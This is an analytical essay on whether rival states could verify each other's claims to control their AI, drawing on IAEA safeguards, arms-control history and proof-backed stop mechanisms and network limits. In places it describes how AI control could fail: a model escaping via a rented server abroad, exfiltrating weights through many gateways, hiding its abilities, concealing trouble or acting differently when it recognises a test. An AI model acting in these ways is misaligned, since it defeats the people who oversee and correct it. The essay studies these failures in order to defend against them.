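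Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the standard agreement's objective: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means moving material out of peaceful use.

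The IAEA uses two numbers to make this objective checkable. The first is the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The second is the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore have to check the metal more often.

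The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, the missing 0.8 kg is far below a significant quantity and may be a measurement error. But a state that took 0.8 kg a month would have 8 kg, one significant quantity, after ten months, so inspectors also look for small losses that add up. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 0.5% error is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as measurements.

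The IAEA keeps the 8 kg figure partly because of cost. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Moore calls any change politically charged and warns that the present figure may leave a gap in safeguards.

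### What Iraq did next to the inspected fuel

Iraq was a party to the treaty. Inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared, and as late as November 1990 they found all of it in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent years on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. The programme mainly used giant magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors had been checking the fuel.

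The inspectors' statement about the declared fuel had been correct. After invading Kuwait, Iraq made plans to divert that fuel, but the war prevented this. More accurate measurements would not have revealed the secret programme, because it didn't depend on the material inspectors were measuring.

Iraq had broken its agreement, which covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. The IAEA had the right to check whether Iraq's declaration was complete, but according to the glossary, its work before the 1990s focused mainly on declared sites. In practice, states had treated the finding about declared material as if it supported Iraq's promise about all its material. A rival would make the same mistake if it accepted valid certificates for every declared AI system without asking about undeclared ones.

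### From declared material to all material

The agency began to change its methods in 1993. In March 1995, its governing board decided that inspectors should check both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations, according to a quotation in IAEA lecture slides. Some of the necessary powers required new legal agreements, and the board approved a standard text for them, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997 (IAEA, 2013).

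A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, certain nuclear waste and the manufacture of specialised equipment, such as magnetic separators of the kind Iraq built. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples. A single speck of enriched uranium on a wall can reveal what a building was used for.

This evidence allows the agency to draw what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that "all nuclear material" in a state remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999, for one state. The agency bases the conclusion on finding no indications of diversion of declared material, secret processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

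"We found no indications" is a weaker statement than "there is nothing to find", and how much weaker depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden programme. If inspectors had an 80% chance of discovering such a programme, finding nothing lowers the rival's estimate to about 2%. If they had a 20% chance, the estimate falls only to about 8%. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible" assurance instead.

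The IAEA's search is extensive. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground, collected nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). To plan where to look, its staff list the routes by which each state could obtain enough material for a bomb, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). One route might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret processing at a declared plant and end with metalworking at a hidden site. Staff give the most attention to routes that would take two years or less, or that involve more sensitive material.

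This method can work because every route to a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and each step in making them usable requires large or unusual equipment. Nobody has a similar list of the ways people could lose control of AI. Nearly all of them would need computer chips, but so do ordinary uses of AI.

For the year 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted both the standard agreement and the protocol. The total was also 75 the year before, for which the IAEA published this breakdown:

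| Type of agreement | States | What the agency concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Standard agreement and protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Standard agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
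| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement (China, France, Russia, UK, US) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left the system as the agreements allow |
| Outdated agreement for states with little or no material | 15 | No conclusion |

The agency limits each conclusion to what its evidence supports, so a reader can tell from the wording whether it has looked for undeclared material. But for the United States and China, the two states most likely to exchange control claims, the conclusion covers only selected facilities. They choose which facilities to make available, and they can withdraw material. The broader conclusion therefore shows that many states will accept intrusive searches when they have given up the weapons in question, but not that two rivals would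 accept such searches of a technology they are racing to develop.

Conclusions can also lapse. The agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, because circumstances beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. It had found nothing suspicious there and could still draw the narrower conclusion. In Iran, the agency could not draw even the narrower conclusion about material at several sites. According to IAEA (2026), inspectors had been unable to check declared uranium, including a large amount that was highly enriched, for nearly a year. In November 2026, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into an enrichment plant or shown them its design.

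### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and had to decide how much evidence of compliance would be enough. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

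To see what the four extra visits might have been worth, suppose the instruments recorded 20 suspicious events in a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance that three visits find at least one | Chance that seven visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Seven visits are better than three, but the table doesn't show whether 92% is enough or 60% too little. That depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how a cheating state would weigh the risk of exposure, and what other military secrets inspectors might learn. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, stresses that neither number came from a technical expert; each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

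The two sides never closed the gap between three and seven inspections, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the category that would have needed on-site inspectors.

Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification. One of the disputes was about hiding a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is large enough, the ground shakes much less, and distant instruments might miss it. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheating state would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and argued that any remaining possibility of it ruled out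 a treaty. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical arguments, but the science did not determine the standard of verification that either side wanted.

Proofs about AI would allow many such disputes. In the earlier power line example, a critic who wanted to block an agreement could always name another event that the world model leaves out. Some of these objections would be correct, and the inspecting state's politicians would have to decide which mattered.

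### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

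Missiles are a good subject for a treaty because inspectors can count them. Many of the banned missiles travelled on trucks and would have been hard to find in a forest. A total ban helped because finding even one missile would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 300 an inspector would learn little from seeing one.

Even so, the count had to be backed by inspections, because the Soviet Union was allowed to keep building a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what left it. The Soviet government, which had once offered three inspections a year, now accepted a permanent foreign presence at a missile plant. The technology had improved since 1963, but the political change under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered more.

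The treaty's political purpose was much broader than its wording. Europeans had feared a nuclear war that could begin with only minutes of warning, and both governments wanted to show that the arms race could be reversed. The treaty did not remove the danger, because each side kept thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit the same cities. It also left some uncertainty about the missiles it banned. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that verification is never 100 percent, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The senators needed to believe that the Soviet Union could not hide enough missiles to make a military difference, but they did not need proof that it was peaceful.

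The narrow evidence eventually lost its value. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that the treaty banned.

### Beer, vaccines and weapons

By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no standing system for checking that its members keep their promise not to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

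Daley uses the work of political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain how biological weapons differ from missiles. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a military use of a technology from a civilian one, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and looks like little else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An inspector would have to see a great deal of innocent work to find the forbidden kind. Daley adds that efforts to create an inspection system also failed because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls.

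Daley places advanced AI between the two cases. A large cluster of AI chips needs power, cooling and parts from a small number of suppliers, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it. But the same cluster may serve scientists and an intelligence agency on the same day.

The comparison with biology seems closer for a control claim than Daley's account suggests, because Daley writes about how much computing a state uses, while a control claim is about how the state's AI systems behave. An AI system that its operators control and one that is about to escape from them can run on the same chips and use the same amount of power. They may even give the same answers for a time. A biologist can take a sample from a fermenter and identify what is growing there, but nobody can yet do the equivalent with the parameters of a large model.

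### How access, espionage and doubt feed one another

Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. The argument starts from a dilemma that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. The dilemma is worst when satellites and spies cannot determine compliance from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

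Daley applies this to an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China must declare any very large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. The argument then runs in a circle:

1. The inspected state fears espionage and restricts what inspectors can see.
2. Restricted access leaves the other side less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians, generals and officials whose support the agreement needs point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of evidence.
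4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive access, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI can help an inspecting state learn secrets from monitoring data faster. A capable AI system could combine a seemingly harmless list of when chips were busy with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers to work out how a laboratory schedules its experiments or how often its equipment fails. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems will be able to extract from data it hands over today. Better monitoring tools can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because they are also more useful for spying.

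Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing each monitoring channel to show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what the other side collected. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but calls it conjecture that this would hold up against a hostile state. Other proposals include testing in advance how an agreement could be evaded, under rules that both sides accept, so that opponents cannot start a new technical controversy whenever a deal comes close. There is a precedent for such joint testing in the international group of scientists who developed methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete test ban, but their work took two decades, and AI is moving much too fast for that.

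Proof certificates fit the idea of filterability unusually well. If a proof checker runs in a jointly guarded data centre, the inspecting state might receive only the statement and the word "valid". The statement itself still reveals some information. For example, a state that proves its model never sends certain commands to a radar station has revealed that the model is connected to one. A certificate also does not reduce doubts about undeclared systems, which require a wide search that is hard to filter. Better certificates could even intensify the argument over access to hidden sites, since those sites would account for most of the remaining doubt.

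History suggests the circle can be broken. The 1963 talks fit Daley's description closely, but many states accepted more access after the failure in Iraq, and by mid-2025, 144 had an additional protocol in force. The INF Treaty put inspectors at the gates of missile factories. The outcome seems to depend on whether each extra piece of access removes more doubt than the fear it creates, and Daley offers no way to measure that. It may also depend on the stakes. Daley assumes that both sides expect the race to continue and would value a warning about the other's progress. If one side thought a short lead would give it a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to share anything.

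### How far the comparison holds

Missiles and plutonium make good evidence because they are closely tied to the danger. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which could carry three warheads, so destroying 100 of them meant that the Soviet Union could launch 300 fewer warheads with SS-20s. A state without enough plutonium or enriched uranium cannot build a nuclear bomb, whatever its intentions.

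Nobody knows how closely a robustness bound is tied to loss of control. If engineers doubled the size of the input change that provably leaves a model's decision the same, they could not predict from any existing theory or experiment whether the risk of losing control of the model would fall by half, fall by a thousandth or stay the same. To find out from experience, researchers would need many systems with different bounds and a record of which ones escaped. No such record exists, and nobody can calculate a useful bound for the largest models. A proof that a system cannot open an outside connection is more like a count of plutonium, because many kinds of escape would need such a connection.

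AI systems also change with every update, whereas a missile cut in half in front of inspectors stays destroyed. Some AI systems show signs of recognising a test and could behave differently during it, while sealed plutonium is the same whether or not an inspector is present. Recognising a test undermines tests more than proofs, however.

The IAEA can match its visits to the days, weeks or months a state would need to make bomb parts, but a copy of an AI model can leave a data centre in minutes or hours. Daley points out that a system which detects a forbidden model only after somebody has copied it provides information but no warning. Any check meant to prevent harm from AI therefore has to run all the time, as a gatekeeper does.

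Nuclear inspections work partly by deterrence. A government considering a secret bomb has to weigh the risk of early discovery, so inspections can discourage violations even if they would miss some. Deterrence works much less well against loss of control, which can happen without a government choosing it. Inspections could still deter recklessness, such as skipping safety work to save time, but they cannot deter an accident that nobody foresaw.

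The AI case may be easier in one respect. The Soviet leadership knew how many missiles it had, so it could learn nothing about its own forces from inspections, which could only expose them to the Americans. A government cannot be as sure that its AI systems are under control, and it has the most to lose if they are not. It would have its own reasons to want a competent outsider to look for problems, provided the outsider could not steal the model.

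## Which claims could narrow proofs support in an agreement?

An outsider looking for problems would need more than a proof certificate. Engineers usually connect narrow evidence to a broad claim with an *assurance argument*, also called a safety case, which the nuclear and railway industries have used for decades. To write one, engineers break the claim into premises and state whether each rests on a proof, a test, an inspection or only an assumption. They also have to explain why the claim would follow if all the premises were true.

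### From a stop command to a control claim

Suppose a declaring state starts with the statement that a stop command halts every declared cluster within 60 seconds. A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together, usually in one data centre. Each cluster has a small controller, separate from the AI chips, that can open the circuit breakers on their power supply. The engineers have proved this about the controller's software:

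if a valid stop message arrives at time *t*, the software orders every breaker on its list to open by *t* + 2 seconds.

To get from there to the claim that its AI is under control, the state has to add ten more premises.

| Premise | Needed for | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller orders the breakers to open within 2 seconds | 60-second halt | Proved | The processor differs from its description in the proof |
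| Every controller runs the proved software | 60-second halt | Inspected | Someone replaces it after the visit |
| The stop message reaches every site within 30 seconds | 60-second halt | Tested | Someone jams the network |
| The chips lose power within 20 seconds of the order | 60-second halt | Tested | Backup batteries keep them running |
| The state has declared every cluster that could run a dangerous system | Halting all its AI | Inspected in part, otherwise assumed | There is a hidden site |
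| No system has a copy or a helper on other computers | Halting all its AI | Proved in part, otherwise assumed | An agent has rented a server abroad |
| Somebody notices the trouble in time | Control | Tested in exercises, otherwise assumed | The AI conceals it |
| The people in charge are willing to send the command | Control | Assumed | Hospitals depend on the same clusters |
| Nothing irreparable happens before the halt | Control | Assumed | An attack takes ten seconds |
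| Updates leave all of this true | Control | Inspected | A new version runs on small computers that nobody declared |
| Being able to stop AI in time counts as controlling it | Control | Assumed | People can switch the AI off but cannot correct it |

The three delays add up to 52 seconds, which leaves 8 to spare. But even the 60-second statement, which sounds like the proved part, depends on an inspection and two kinds of test. For example, data centres have batteries that keep the computers running during a power cut. If the electricians put a breaker on the wrong side of the batteries, it will open as the proof requires, but the chips will keep running. A drill would reveal this mistake, which the proof cannot rule out.

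The word "every" also makes the claim hard to meet. If the state has 40 clusters and the power cut fails independently 1% of the time at each, the chance that all 40 halt is only 67%. Engineers could install two breakers in series at each cluster, either of which cuts the power. If the two fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the chance that all 40 clusters halt rises to 99.6%.

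The last premise in the table is easy to overlook because it is about the meaning of "control". The European Union's definition of loss of control covers the ability to direct and modify a model as well as to shut it down, so a government using that definition would reject the final step even if it accepted everything before it.

Doubts about the premises add up. If the inspecting state has no doubt about the proof and a 5% doubt about each of the other ten premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50%. If the premises are independent, the chance that they all hold is 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument without assuming independence, the inspecting state would have to reduce its average doubt about the ten premises to 0.5%, and improving the proof would not help. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports the control claim. The claim could still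 be true, since the AI on a hidden cluster might be under control.

### A company's argument and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real assurance argument, though for one company's models rather than a whole country's. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports its conclusion there with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

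Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for the claim about unnoticed misalignment, none of them a mathematical theorem: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It describes what each line shows in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make such misalignment "very unlikely".

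Whether weak pieces of evidence add up like this depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines bring the suspicion down to 1.5%. If the four are really one line of evidence in different forms, it falls only to 11%. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a weakness the lines might share, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

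METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

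So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters for a control claim because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe is different from one that people control. Limited capability is a good reason for calm today, but it stops being one as the models improve, and a control claim also covers the future.

### What a foreign government would see

A rival state would be in a worse position than METR. To be reassured by the same argument, it would have to know how capable the other side's best unreleased models are, which a competitor would be very reluctant to reveal. The declaring state would also find it awkward to say that its AI is safe because it isn't very capable yet, and its rival might suspect that the models had hidden some of their abilities.

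The public version of the report would be a poor substitute. Jurkovic and colleagues found that examples missing from it made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a foreign reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to know it.

More access does not solve this for outsiders either. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed the different question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen far more private data for this assessment and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Many of those developers are in China, so Anthropic would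 want to keep this evidence from a Chinese inspector. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory should expect the same treatment.

Reviewers who see the evidence may still disagree with the company about what it shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a treaty used a threshold like that, one state could accuse another of crossing it. Agreement may be harder between states, since METR is an independent group in the same country as Anthropic and has no military stake in the answer.

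A foreign government that can't see the private evidence should therefore give little weight to another state's overall risk assessment and ask for evidence it can check for itself. The other state could share a certificate for a stop controller, because neither the proof nor the controller reveals how anyone trained a model. The certificate addresses a much narrower question than METR's, but the inspecting state can trust it without relying on anyone's judgement of a model's character.

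### Five possible treaty statements

Negotiators could choose statements of very different breadth.

| Statement | What engineers would prove | What inspectors would check | How it could be true while control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop command halts every declared cluster within 60 seconds | The controller's software reacts in time | Controllers, breakers and batteries, with regular drills | Nobody sends the command, or a copy runs elsewhere |
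| Declared systems send data only to addresses on an agreed list, and only at an agreed rate | The gateway software blocks everything else | That no other cable or radio link leaves the building | The AI does harm through a permitted address |
| No model runs on a declared cluster without a valid certificate that it stays within agreed limits | A gatekeeper enforces the limits, and the start-up software rejects uncertified models | Which models and software the chips are running | The harmful actions are within the limits |
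| Neither state trains a new model with more than an agreed amount of computing | Very little, perhaps that a log of the work adds up | Chips, power use and records across the whole country | A model that already exists escapes |
| Each state keeps its AI under human control | Nothing, until the states agree on a definition | Every premise in the earlier argument | It could not, but nobody could tell whether it was true |

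A general promise to keep AI under control is the only claim that rules out loss of control by definition, but it is also the only one that nobody could show a state had broken without a disaster. A claim that a stop mechanism will shut the AI down within 60 seconds doesn't rule out loss of control, but it can be tested. If a drill took 75 seconds, the claim would be false, and both sides would have to accept the result.

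The network limit may be the most valuable of the five, mainly because it caps how fast data can leave. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a million megabytes. If the gateway software provably lets out no more than one megabyte a second, copying the whole model takes at least eleven and a half days. That rate would still let 5,000 people receive answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about four bytes per token.

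The limit in the statement should apply to all of a state's gateways combined. If a state has a thousand gateways, each with its own limit of one megabyte a second, and every cluster holds the same model, the model could leave in a thousand pieces in 17 minutes. Even a combined limit wouldn't stop short messages. A stolen password takes up perhaps 20 bytes, and an order to another computer to start an attack isn't much longer.

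The stop mechanism and the network limit support each other. On its own, the stop mechanism works only if someone notices an escape before it is over, and an escape might take minutes. The network limit gives people more than eleven days to notice a model leaking out through the gateway, and they can then stop it within a minute. The proofs still don't show that somebody will notice, but the limit makes that assumption much easier to believe.

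The rule that every model needs a certificate seems more ambitious than the other two claims, but its value depends on the agreed limits. If these only forbid a list of commands, the rule has all the weaknesses of that list. It would also be the most burdensome of the three for states that update their models weekly. Negotiators could reasonably leave it for a later agreement.

The two governments could still put the general promise in the preamble, as the purpose of the narrower duties. The preamble could accurately say that the duties are meant "to reduce the risk of loss of control", but it should not say that they *ensure* control.

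### Proof as the whole answer or as a part

Tegmark and Omohundro would probably find every statement in the table inadequate, because they believe proof is the only path to guaranteed control. Dalrymple and colleagues share the goal of guaranteed control but also value partial successes, such as a kill switch with a proof that it works.

These views differ less than they seem to. A stop controller cannot guarantee control, but it can be a first step toward removing particular ways of losing it. For governments that must negotiate about the AI they have now, this narrower aim is more useful, because nobody can yet supply the proof that a guarantee requires.

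*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) gives mathematical proof a smaller role, as a way to check some of the code that models write. Dong Ting, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University's security studies centre, opens with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. Dong calls for independent tests before release and, after release, tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. The essay concludes that verification "cannot be a one-off certificate" and has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

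This is right about model certificates, which lapse with every update. It applies less to fixed equipment such as a stop controller, where only the inspections have to continue. Dong's records would help there, though they would help people investigate an escape rather than prevent one.

The demand for joint design also has a political reason. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" have also become tools of industrial policy, because American institutions write the standards for products that American companies build. To Beijing, an evaluation system built around those companies' closed models looks inseparable from the companies' interests, while a safety pledge that no outsider can check offers Washington little reassurance. An assurance argument written entirely by one side could therefore fail to convince the other even if every premise were true. Proofs reduce this problem a little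 because a proof checker gives the same result in both countries, but someone still has to choose the statement to prove.

### Limiting training instead of certifying behaviour

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. They would rather not rely on claims about a model's behaviour at all, because they think nobody can say with any certainty how it will act in situations that differ from its training. If they are right, a certificate of good behaviour would give little assurance, and it makes more sense to count something physical.

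They measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. States could keep using existing models. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them, starting with whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

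The strict limit makes hidden sites a bigger problem. A thousand chips, if each managed 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the prohibited level in under twelve days and DeepSeek-R1's level in about six and a half weeks. A site of that size could probably stay hidden. However, a violation at that level would not produce one of today's best models.

The limits would also weaken over time. If researchers made training three times as efficient every year, then after five years 10^24 operations would be enough to train a model that takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips, and the proposed methods include interviews and whistleblowers.

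METR's review lends this approach some support. If risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, then a limit on capability preserves the best evidence of safety that anyone has, which continued progress would erode. But the agreement would not show that existing models are under control, and those have become considerably more capable since Scher and colleagues wrote. They also acknowledge major drawbacks, including the loss of useful technology, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets, and they say the political will does not yet exist.

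A training limit complements a proved stop mechanism by slowing the arrival of systems that might defeat the mechanism. The mechanism covers the systems that the limit allows.

### What rivals could develop together

States that accept any of these statements will need tools for checking them, and a tool that only one side built will not convince the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of joint work by whether each might advance dangerous capabilities, give a rival an advantage, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. It concludes that researching verification methods and writing shared protocols are less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing models together.

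They use "verification" to mean any way to check a claim about an AI system, including chip counts and audits. They are much less hopeful about formal verification, which they call "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people. That is still broadly true of the models, but AI has since made proofs about ordinary software far easier to produce, so the equipment around a model is a more promising subject for joint work than it was in 2025.

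If states develop tools together, a rival could plant a flaw in one and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. A simpler defence for proof checkers is for each state to write its own, which it can do once the two have agreed on a file format for certificates.

They also warn that formal methods can uncover properties of a system that its developers did not know about. When a proof tool fails to prove that a gateway blocks every forbidden connection, it may produce an example of one that gets through, which an attacker could use. The declaring state should therefore run the proof tool itself and hand over only the finished certificate.

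Permissive Action Links are an encouraging precedent for sharing a stop mechanism. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It could do so because both sides gained from avoiding an accident and because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Both conditions also hold for a stop controller, so a state could publish the controller's design and proof, and its rival could install the same device even if the two never agreed on inspections.

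Dong independently makes almost the same proposal as the paper, asking Chinese and American scientists to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project and to work out how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets. This suggests that the paper's optimism isn't only one side's view, although none of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution.

### When a certificate creates false confidence

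A valid certificate could leave people worse informed than no certificate. A minister who hears that a rival's stop mechanism is "mathematically proven" may remember only that the rival's AI is proven safe, and then cut the budget for finding undeclared sites. The declaring state could make the same mistake and skip its drills. Engineers might also spend their time on whatever they can prove, even if other dangers are greater.

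Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to discuss verification in audits of AI companies. In Cotra's view, the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Anthropic's eight claims are more structured than this suggests, but the criticism still applies because no single observation could refute the statement that something is "somewhat unlikely".

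Supporters of proof reply that explicit assumptions are easier to contest, and there is some evidence for this. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. Reviewers and a company can argue in such detail only if the argument is written down.

The reply works best for experts with access to the evidence. METR revised its view of Anthropic's monitoring because it saw examples that the public did not. A critic who knows a premise is doubtful but can't see the evidence can do little more than say so. The reply works less well for ministers and voters, who will never read the list of assumptions.

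The worked argument about the stop command is flawed because nothing in its table requires the clusters to stay off. An automatic system could restore the power a minute after the halt, perhaps because it was programmed to recover from blackouts, and all eleven premises would still be true. Someone who read the table line by line might notice this gap, which the valid certificate alone would give them no reason to look for. The engineers could then add a requirement that the breakers stay open until two named officials close them by hand.

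An agreement could make that kind of reading routine. It could require the declaring state to hand over the full table of premises with every certificate, and let the inspecting state add premises of its own. It could also restrict what either government may announce, much as nuclear inspectors limit their conclusions to what they have checked. After a successful inspection, the governments could announce only that the declared clusters halted within 60 seconds on a certain date. If inspectors lost access to the controllers, the governments would have to stop making even that statement, although the proof would still be valid.
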